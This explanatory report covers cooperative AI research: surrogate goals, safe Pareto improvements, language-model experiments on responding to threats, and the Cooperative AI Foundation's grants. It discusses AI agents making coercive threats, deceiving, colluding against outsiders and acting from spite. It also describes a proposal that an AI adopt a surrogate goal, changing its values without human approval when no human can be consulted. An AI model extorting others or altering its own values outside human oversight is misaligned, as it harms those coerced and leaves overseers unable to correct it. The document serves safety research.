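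A harder problem is that the parties may not expect the mixed equilibrium. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out that each player in Chicken may expect the other to swerve. If both expect to win the whole prize, no split looks like an improvement to both. Even a player that expects less has a reason to overstate its expectations, since doing so may get it a larger share.

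### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is meant to make a failed negotiation less harmful without changing the parties' demands or settling who should get what. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the following year.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give a simple example of a surrogate goal. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves the local market. An AI agent decides for Bob, and he tells it to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. If the agent refuses and she burns it, Bob loses nothing.

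Clifton works through the same idea using the threat game described earlier. Adopting a surrogate goal gives Threatener a new option, which Clifton assumes is slightly cheaper to carry out:

| | Target's agent gives in | Target's agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat against the true goal** | Target −5, Threatener 5 | Target −10, Threatener −2 |
| **Threat against the surrogate goal** | Target −5, Threatener 5 | Target 0, Threatener −1.9 |

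Threatening the surrogate goal is never worse for Threatener than threatening the true one, and it is better whenever the agent refuses. If the agent refuses one threat in five, Threatener expects 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 1.9 = 3.62 from threatening the surrogate goal and 3.60 from threatening the true one. The surrogate goal reduces Target's expected loss from 6 to 4. It does not stop successful extortion, because Target still pays when its agent gives in.

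A surrogate goal also makes threats slightly more attractive. A threat against the true goal is worth making as long as the agent refuses less than 71.4 per cent of the time (5/7). For the surrogate goal, the limit is 72.5 per cent (5/6.9). The difference needs to stay small, and it is small here because the threatener loses only slightly less by carrying out the surrogate threat.

Clifton lists several conditions for surrogate goals to work. One is that the threatener must believe that the agent really cares about the surrogate goal. This may be hard to show, since others are unlikely to be able to read an advanced AI system's goals directly. The agent could demonstrate the goal through its behaviour, but pursuing a goal its principal doesn't share might get in the way of the real ones. Clifton suggests that a zero-knowledge proof might reveal the surrogate goal without revealing how the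 agent will respond to a threat.

The agent must also be about as likely to give in to a threat as before. If it refused surrogate threats one time in four instead of one in five, Threatener would expect a payoff of only about 3.28 from them and would go back to threatening the true goal. If it gave in more readily, Target would pay more often.

Finally, Target must not apply the same reasoning to the surrogate goal itself. Once it cares about that goal, it might adopt a second surrogate to protect the first, and so on. Each new goal has to be slightly more attractive to threaten than the last, so a long chain could leave Target much worse off than a single surrogate would.

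### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022), Oesterheld and Conitzer generalised surrogate goals to a class of changes that are Pareto improvements however the delegates would have played.

In their main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each leaves the decision to a commission that it trusts to bargain better than its parliament could. Each commission chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. Each country is better off raising an army whatever the other does, so both will. If both then demand the desert, they fight a devastating war. Neither parliament can say how likely this is.

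The parliaments can instead agree to forbid both commissions to raise an army, and to tell them to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. Each instruction applies only if the other country gives the same one. The commissions now face a game with the same structure as before, so they should make the same demands. If they would have gone to war, the only result now is that two leaders claim the same desert. Otherwise, each country does as well as it would have done before.

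The argument assumes that the delegates never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that removing such options doesn't change how they play. It also assumes that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Let Π(Γ) be the outcome when the delegates play the game Γ. A new game Γ′ is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if every principal is certain to value Π(Γ′) at least as highly as Π(Γ). The principals don't need to assign a probability to any outcome.

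In some games, only one principal needs to change its instructions. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two robots that share a resource. The first has an incentive to steal from it, so the second guards it, which slows both down. If the first robot's owner binds it not to steal, the second no longer needs to guard the resource.

Finding a safe Pareto improvement of this type is NP-complete. Oesterheld and Conitzer showed that it takes only polynomial time if the principals can create new options for their delegates and decide which feasible payoffs each leads to, so the work does not grow exponentially with the size of the game.

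Later work applied the idea to cases other than instructing delegates. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers someone who decides which game others will play, for instance whether Alice and Bob should play Chicken or receive $5 each. The better choice usually depends on how they would play Chicken, but sometimes it is possible to tell that one game is better than another without knowing how either would be played.

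*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), by DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, covers programs that renegotiate. Each program makes its original demand. If the demands clash and both programs are willing to renegotiate, each proposes a less destructive outcome, and they accept it if their proposals match. In DiGiovanni's example, one AI demands half the influence over a successor's values and the other demands 80 per cent, backed by a doomsday device. Without renegotiation, the device goes off. The renegotiating versions make the same demands but fall back on a struggle for control without the device. States could use the trusted war simulator described earlier in the same way, keeping their demands but accepting a simulated war if bargaining fails.

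Oesterheld himself objects that the original argument shows only that the new instructions are better than telling the delegates to play the real game, not that they are better than every other instruction a principal could give. Aliceland might do better by telling its commission always to demand the desert, and then the default is no longer the right comparison. DiGiovanni and colleagues tried to address this by looking for changes that improve on any programs the parties might have started with.

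### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues ran what they believe to be the first experiments on surrogate goals. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they checked and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. It threatens either to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant or, in the surrogate version, to burn as much money as spreading the rumours would cost. A model with the right surrogate goal should give in to both threats equally often.

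They compared four methods:

- **Prompting:** They explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning:** They trained the model further on examples, so that it would respond to surrogate threats as it had responded to ordinary ones.
- **Three steps:** One prompt asked whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, another translated it into the ordinary threat, and a third asked for a response to the translation.
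- **Three steps with trained translation:** This was the same procedure, but with a model fine-tuned to translate.

The three-step method separates the prompts so that the prompt for deciding whether to give in does not include the surrogate threat. Including it might make the model refuse more often, because the surrogate threat is harmless.

Fine-tuning matched the ordinary responses most closely. The three-step method came a close second and prompting did much worse, but the three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios, nobody had made a threat but the models could still prevent money from burning. The three-step method changed how often they did so by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed it by about 9 points. Prompting changed it by slightly over 5 points when the model could reason before answering, and by more than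 10 when it could not.

These results come from old models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many of the threats that the three-step method produced usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The default behaviour was also partly artificial, because Oesterheld and colleagues wrote instructions to make the models' responses more varied and sensible. Without these instructions, some models never gave in to threats and others gave in to pointless ones.

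The threats in the experiments were fixed texts, so no threatener had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal. The experiments therefore tested whether a model can behave as required, but not whether it can convince anyone else that it has the goal. Real threats may also be harder to translate into threats against the surrogate goal. For example, Bob's agent could answer hostile advertisements with its own campaign, but it is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

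### How often improvements exist

Sauerberg and Oesterheld asked how many games allow a safe Pareto improvement. They worked with token games, in which players choose symbols that have no effect by themselves. Before choosing, the players commit to the actions they will take after each combination of symbols.

In one version of Chicken, Column has a third option, Concede, which gives Row 8 and Column 0. Column would never choose it, because swerving always gives Column more. But the players can use it if they can also commit to paying each other:

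| Choices | Original payoffs | Token game payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| **Both dare** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| **Row dares, Column swerves** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| **Row swerves, Column dares** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| **Both swerve** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If Row's symbol is dare and Column's is swerve, Column actually concedes and Row pays Column 3, leaving Row with 5 and Column with 3. If both symbols are dare, the players crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, for an average of −2 each. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players have the same incentives as before to dare or swerve. Whatever they choose, neither does worse than in the original game.

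To see how common such opportunities are, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 actions. Oesterheld and Conitzer's original method found an improvement in 6.4 per cent of them. Token games without payments raised this to 9.0 per cent, and token games with payments to 46.3 per cent. With payments, however, only one player could gain in 33 per cent of all games, which leaves about 13 per cent in which both could. Payments also made it harder to agree on which improvement to choose, since the players could argue over who should pay whom.

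With an outside investor, the method works in almost any game in which the players' total payoff varies. In the same Chicken game without Concede, every outcome except a crash gives the players a total of 6. The players sell the investor a security that pays 24 if both symbols are "dare". If that happens, they avoid the crash, collect 6 between them and pay out 24, which leaves them with −18, the same total as if they had crashed. Their incentives are therefore unchanged, but they keep the price of the security. If each dares one time in six, the security is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. Selling it at that price raises their combined expected payoff from 5.33 to 6.

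All this assumes that players can transfer any amount of value without loss. That may be reasonable for firms but is much less so for states at war. Random payoffs are also a poor way to estimate how often real conflicts have the required structure.

### Why the parties might not adopt them

Even when a safe Pareto improvement exists, the parties may not use it. DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI systems probably will use one, but that the risk they won't is large enough to justify the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda.

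Making conflict less harmful may encourage parties to risk it, much as insurance can encourage carelessness. An AI that would have demanded 50 per cent might demand 60 once it knows that a clash will do little damage. The other side may therefore refuse to join an arrangement that limits the damage unless it can verify that joining will not raise the demands it faces. A party that stays out might also bargain harder against those known to have joined. If several such arrangements are available, the parties may insist on different ones and again fail to agree.

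DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé found conditions under which each party would still choose to take part. But their proof assumes that the parties commit simultaneously and can check how each other's programs would have responded to different programs. It also assumes that nobody expects those who stay out to punish those who take part. DiGiovanni wants to know which of these assumptions are needed.

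Surrogate goals may work only if AI systems adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. An AI that sets its demands before adopting a surrogate goal can demand more than it would otherwise dare, because it knows that the coming threats will be harmless. If it adopts the goal first, it sets its demands knowing that it will care about threats against that goal.

Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. DiGiovanni imagines a company that, as a precaution, forbids its AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give that approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult a human. The Center plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would close off such options, and to persuade AI companies to keep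 the options open where this would require little of them.

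## What the Cooperative AI Foundation did with these questions

The paper by Dafoe and colleagues led to the creation of a charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation, to fund work on the problems the paper describes. A commentary in *Nature* announced the foundation on 4 May 2021, with a $15 million commitment from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit concerned with the quality of life of future generations. That funder is now Macroscopic Ventures, according to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* page.

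The Cooperative AI Foundation has ties to all three agendas. In November 2026, it listed five trustees, including Dafoe and Thore Graepel, who both worked on *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. Clifton is also a trustee and is a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures. The foundation's first major grant went to the laboratory of Conitzer, who is an adviser. Some of the people who posed the questions therefore help decide which questions get funded. Advisers may apply for grants, but outside reviewers then play a large part in assessing their applications.

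### The premise behind the mission

The foundation's mission is to improve the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI for the benefit of all. This makes sense only if better cooperators do more good than harm with their skills. Dafoe and colleagues call this the Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial, which holds that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to make people in general better off. They give two theoretical arguments and one historical argument.

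By definition, cooperation benefits those who cooperate, while harm to outsiders is a side effect. Dafoe and colleagues think that if everyone gets better at cooperating, the direct benefits will often outweigh the side effects. They admit that this depends on the setting and on who gains the skill. Their hypothesis is about "broad" improvement, so it does not cover a skill that only price-fixing firms have learned.

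Research on cooperation may also make agents better at coercion, but Dafoe and colleagues expect gains in coercive skill to largely cancel out, just as two chess players who both train gain little advantage over each other. Gains in cooperative skill add up, because each party benefits when others become better cooperators.

In Clifton's threat game, the gains from coercion cancel out if two parties both learn to make credible threats and both always give in. Each gains 5 from its own threats and loses 5 to the other's. But if each refuses one threat in five, each expects to gain 3.60 from its own threats and lose 6 to the other's. Both then expect to be 2.40 worse off than if neither could make threats, and the whole loss comes from threats that they carry out. If only one party can make credible threats, and the other still refuses one in five, the first expects to gain 3.60 and the other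 to lose 6.

Dafoe and colleagues concede that their argument works best for coercion that only transfers wealth. For destructive threats, they rely on deterrence. They claim that nuclear weapons have not made the world more destructive, because leaders who have them treat one another more cautiously. The record so far is weak evidence for this, since a single nuclear war would reverse that conclusion. Deterrence could make wars ten times rarer and still double the expected damage if the remaining wars were twenty times as destructive.

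The historical argument is that large cooperative structures seem to have been more effective than small parasitic or rivalrous ones, both in the evolution from single cells to animal societies and in the growth of tribes into states. This history is better evidence that cooperation helps a group win than that it helps everyone, because a state can outdo its neighbours by conquering them. Dafoe and colleagues themselves think competition between groups plausibly drove these transitions.

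The hypothesis would matter less if researchers could find skills that help cooperation more than coercion. One candidate is skill at cheap talk, meaning messages that bind no one and don't directly affect payoffs, because an agent can ignore a channel that doesn't benefit it. Multilateral commitment devices may be another.

The foundation has made this search part of its policy. It wants to fund "differential progress", meaning research that advances cooperation more than it advances abilities that can also be used for harm. It gives commitment as an example of such an ability. The policy is a sensible precaution in case the hypothesis is wrong, but it does not settle which commitment devices deserve support.

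### Grants for research on commitment

The Cooperative AI Foundation awarded a 2021–2025 grant of $500,000 to Conitzer's Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon, and the foundation's funder promised the lab another $3 million. The aim was to develop a game theory suited to advanced AI agents, with a focus on achieving cooperation. Conitzer and Oesterheld published *Foundations of Cooperative AI* during the grant period.

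Conitzer has since helped to test commitment devices on language models, in a project called CoopEval. Emanuel Tewolde, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon with a fellowship from the foundation, described the results in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* in September 2026. Six language models played one another in five games and made more than 50,000 decisions. The researchers kept the games and models the same and changed only the mechanism available to the players. On their scale, 0 is the result if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates. The averages below are for four social dilemmas.

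| Mechanism | What it adds | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | Nothing | 0.072 |
| **Reputation, long history** | The partner's record and the records of earlier partners | 0.227 |
| **Reputation, short history** | The partner's own recent record | 0.321 |
| **Repetition** | More rounds with the same partner | 0.587 |
| **Mediation** | The option of delegating to a third party | 0.695 |
| **Contracts** | Payments between players that depend on their actions | 0.801 |

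In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, a score of 0.801 would correspond to an average payoff of 2.60, against 1.14 without any mechanism.

This ranking does not follow from game theory alone. Tewolde and colleagues proved that each of the four kinds of mechanism can sustain, in a subgame perfect equilibrium, any outcome that every player strictly prefers to a Nash equilibrium. Tewolde suggests that contracts and mediators are easier for the models to understand. A contract spells out the new incentives, while a player who sees only a partner's record has to work out what it means. Longer records made the results worse. Tewolde warns that other versions of the same mechanisms might rank differently.

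The researchers also simulated what happens if models that earn more become more common. Scores rose to 0.992 with repetition, 1.000 with mediation and 0.999 with contracts, but fell to 0.021 with no mechanism.

These results show that current models can use a commitment device when given one. The game itself enforces the contracts, so the results do not show whether models can judge if a device is trustworthy. Tewolde and colleagues are still studying whether the same mechanisms help agents collude against outsiders.

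A related study tested cooperation between agents that know they make similar decisions, an idea close to Conitzer and Oesterheld's point about copies. Models generally cooperated more when given a higher similarity score. But random scores had nearly the same effect as scores from a meaningful test, so someone could probably exploit such a model by faking similarity.

In 2024, the Cooperative AI Foundation gave Matthias Gerstgrasser and David Parkes at Harvard $140,000 to study how an agent can learn to commit as a leader. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, a leader commits to a strategy and the other players choose their best responses to it. The leader may be a player or the designer of the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a designer could commit to fining defectors, which would have the same effect as the smart-contract deposit described earlier.

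Learning to lead is hard because the leader cannot tell how good a commitment is until the others have adapted to it. Gerstgrasser and Parkes aimed to develop learning methods for leaders who want to promote cooperation among others. A selfish leader could presumably use similar methods.

The foundation gave another $134,175 to Dylan Hadfield-Menell at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a contest in 2023. The contest used Melting Pot, a set of simulated environments for testing groups of learning agents. The scenarios tested coordination, bargaining, and enforcement or commitment, and agents had to deal with partners they had not met before. The contest drew 672 submissions from 117 teams, which competed for $10,000 in prizes.

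Joseph Halpern at Cornell received $123,682 for work on intentions. Part of the project is designing ways for agents to signal what they intend, and to reward or punish one another based on how reliable those signals are. This bears on Clifton's question of when one agent has reason to believe another.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's grant most relevant to the worry about threats went to Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University. Hatz received 639,830 Swedish kronor for 2025–2026 to find practical ways of measuring coercive capabilities in AI systems and to model the risks at different levels of capability. Dafoe and colleagues had asked whether researchers could build tests of an agent's coercive disposition, which is different from capability and perhaps easier to interpret. A model that can make others believe its threats can probably make them believe its promises too, so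 a high capability score might mean that the model would use extortion or that it would negotiate reliably.

Another grant, of £74,344, supports Mia Taylor's research at the Center on Long-Term Risk on how models acquire goals such as spite. Spite can make a threat credible without a commitment device. In the threat game, carrying out the threat lowers Threatener's payoff by 2 and Target's by 10. A Threatener that values each unit of Target's loss at more than 0.2 would carry out the threat willingly.

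It is too early to judge most of this work. Tilli (2025) acknowledged in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* that many of the projects the foundation had funded by the end of 2024 were still unfinished.

### The 2025 report on multi-agent risks

The foundation also published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a long technical report on what can go wrong when AI agents interact. The report lists commitment and trust among seven factors that can cause groups of AI agents to fail. Clifton helped to organise it, and Conitzer and Oesterheld contributed. Its views are those of the contributors and not necessarily the foundation's.

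One danger is that people and other agents will trust AI agents too little, because AI agents can persuade and deceive, and their owners can easily create or delete them. Many useful agreements would then never happen. Even agents that perform well from day to day may come under pressure to break their word when the stakes are high.

Devices that create trust can also cause harm. Ransomware works better if victims are sure they will get their data back after paying, so a credible promise can help an extortionist. An agent can use a commitment to shift risks onto others, or bind itself to a generous policy that others exploit. In a network of agents, one commitment may trigger others and spread the damage.

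Mistaken commitments are especially dangerous in war. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system, often called Dead Hand, to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. Once the system was triggered, there would have been little chance to stop the launch. Two British airmen died in 2003 when a US missile battery running in automatic mode destroyed their aircraft. The operators had one minute to override the system, but they trusted it.

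Hammond and colleagues want humans to stay involved in high-stakes decisions, but they recognise that some commitments may be credible only if no human can intervene. Using the earlier payoffs, suppose a human lets a commitment stand with probability q and otherwise overrides it. In the threat game, Target expects to lose 10q by refusing and 5 by giving in, so the threat works only if q is above 1/2. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose Row promises to cooperate if and only if Column does, but defects if the human overrides the promise. Column expects 3q from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so the promise works if q is above 1/3.

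So at q = 0.4, the promise works but the threat fails. If the threatened harm to Target were 20 instead of 10, however, the threat would work at any q above 1/4. Human overrides may therefore protect least against the most destructive threats.

Hammond and colleagues also recommend research on agents that can renegotiate commitments fairly when circumstances change. They suggest giving each agent a unique identifier, which would make reputation systems possible, and working out who is liable for harm that agents cause. An agent could still build a reputation for carrying out threats, but only if it accepted the losses from doing so and escaped punishment afterwards.

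Reputation requires monitoring, which can threaten privacy. Hammond and colleagues point to cryptographic methods that could prove how a developer trained a model, or that a particular model produced an output. Finally, they recommend research on agents that read or simulate one another, as in program games, though they note that this kind of mutual transparency had no practical applications yet.

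### Priorities since 2025

In 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation accepted three proposals worth about £660,000 in total, less than half of what it had budgeted, according to its *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025*. Most applications fell outside its scope, so it narrowed and clarified the next call.

That call gave high priority to evaluating what AI systems can do and tend to do, where this affects cooperation. Caltech's *Cooperative AI Research Grants 2025* lists six other areas, including collusion, transparency and ways to give agents incentives to cooperate. Commitment is not a separate area, but a project on it could fit under several of them.

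The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* also warned applicants that theory with very restrictive assumptions was less likely to be relevant to advanced AI. Much of the work on program games relies on such assumptions. Experiments such as CoopEval fit the new priorities better.

In June 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation again named commitment as a research topic, in a joint call for research on large populations of AI agents that serve different people and organisations. *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* offered up to $10 million in total and up to $1 million per project. ARIA is a British research funding agency. One of the call's four research areas is stress-testing the protocols for identity, reputation and commitment that agents use across different platforms. This fits the doubts Sun and colleagues raised about commitment devices.

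The full text of the Cooperative AI Foundation's funding call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, lists all three founding agendas among the earlier work that informed it. Applicants had to explain why commercial interests were unlikely to solve the problem they proposed to work on. The call closed in August, with decisions due in autumn, but the foundation's website showed no awards as of 24 November.

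The priorities may change again. When the Cooperative AI Foundation advertised for its first chief executive, it said in *Chief Executive Officer* that AI had advanced faster than expected and that even its understanding of cooperative AI might need to evolve. Fernández Ashman (2026) announced in *CAIF Appoints First CEO* that Brigit Goebelbecker, from the UK's AI Security Institute, would take the post in October.

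### Questions without a grant

The grants cover the game theory of AI agents, learning to commit, signals of intention and the measurement of coercion. None of the grants the foundation had listed by July 2025 was specifically for research on surrogate goals or commitment races. None funded the experiments Clifton wanted on when people believe an AI system's commitments, or research on the gap between a program's output and what a machine actually does. The lists omit four grants from 2025 and all later ones, so the foundation may have funded some of this work.

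Others, including the Center on Long-Term Risk, have studied surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements. The foundation lists no grant to compare multilateral and unilateral devices, which is more surprising because its policy of differential progress depends on knowing which devices favour cooperation.
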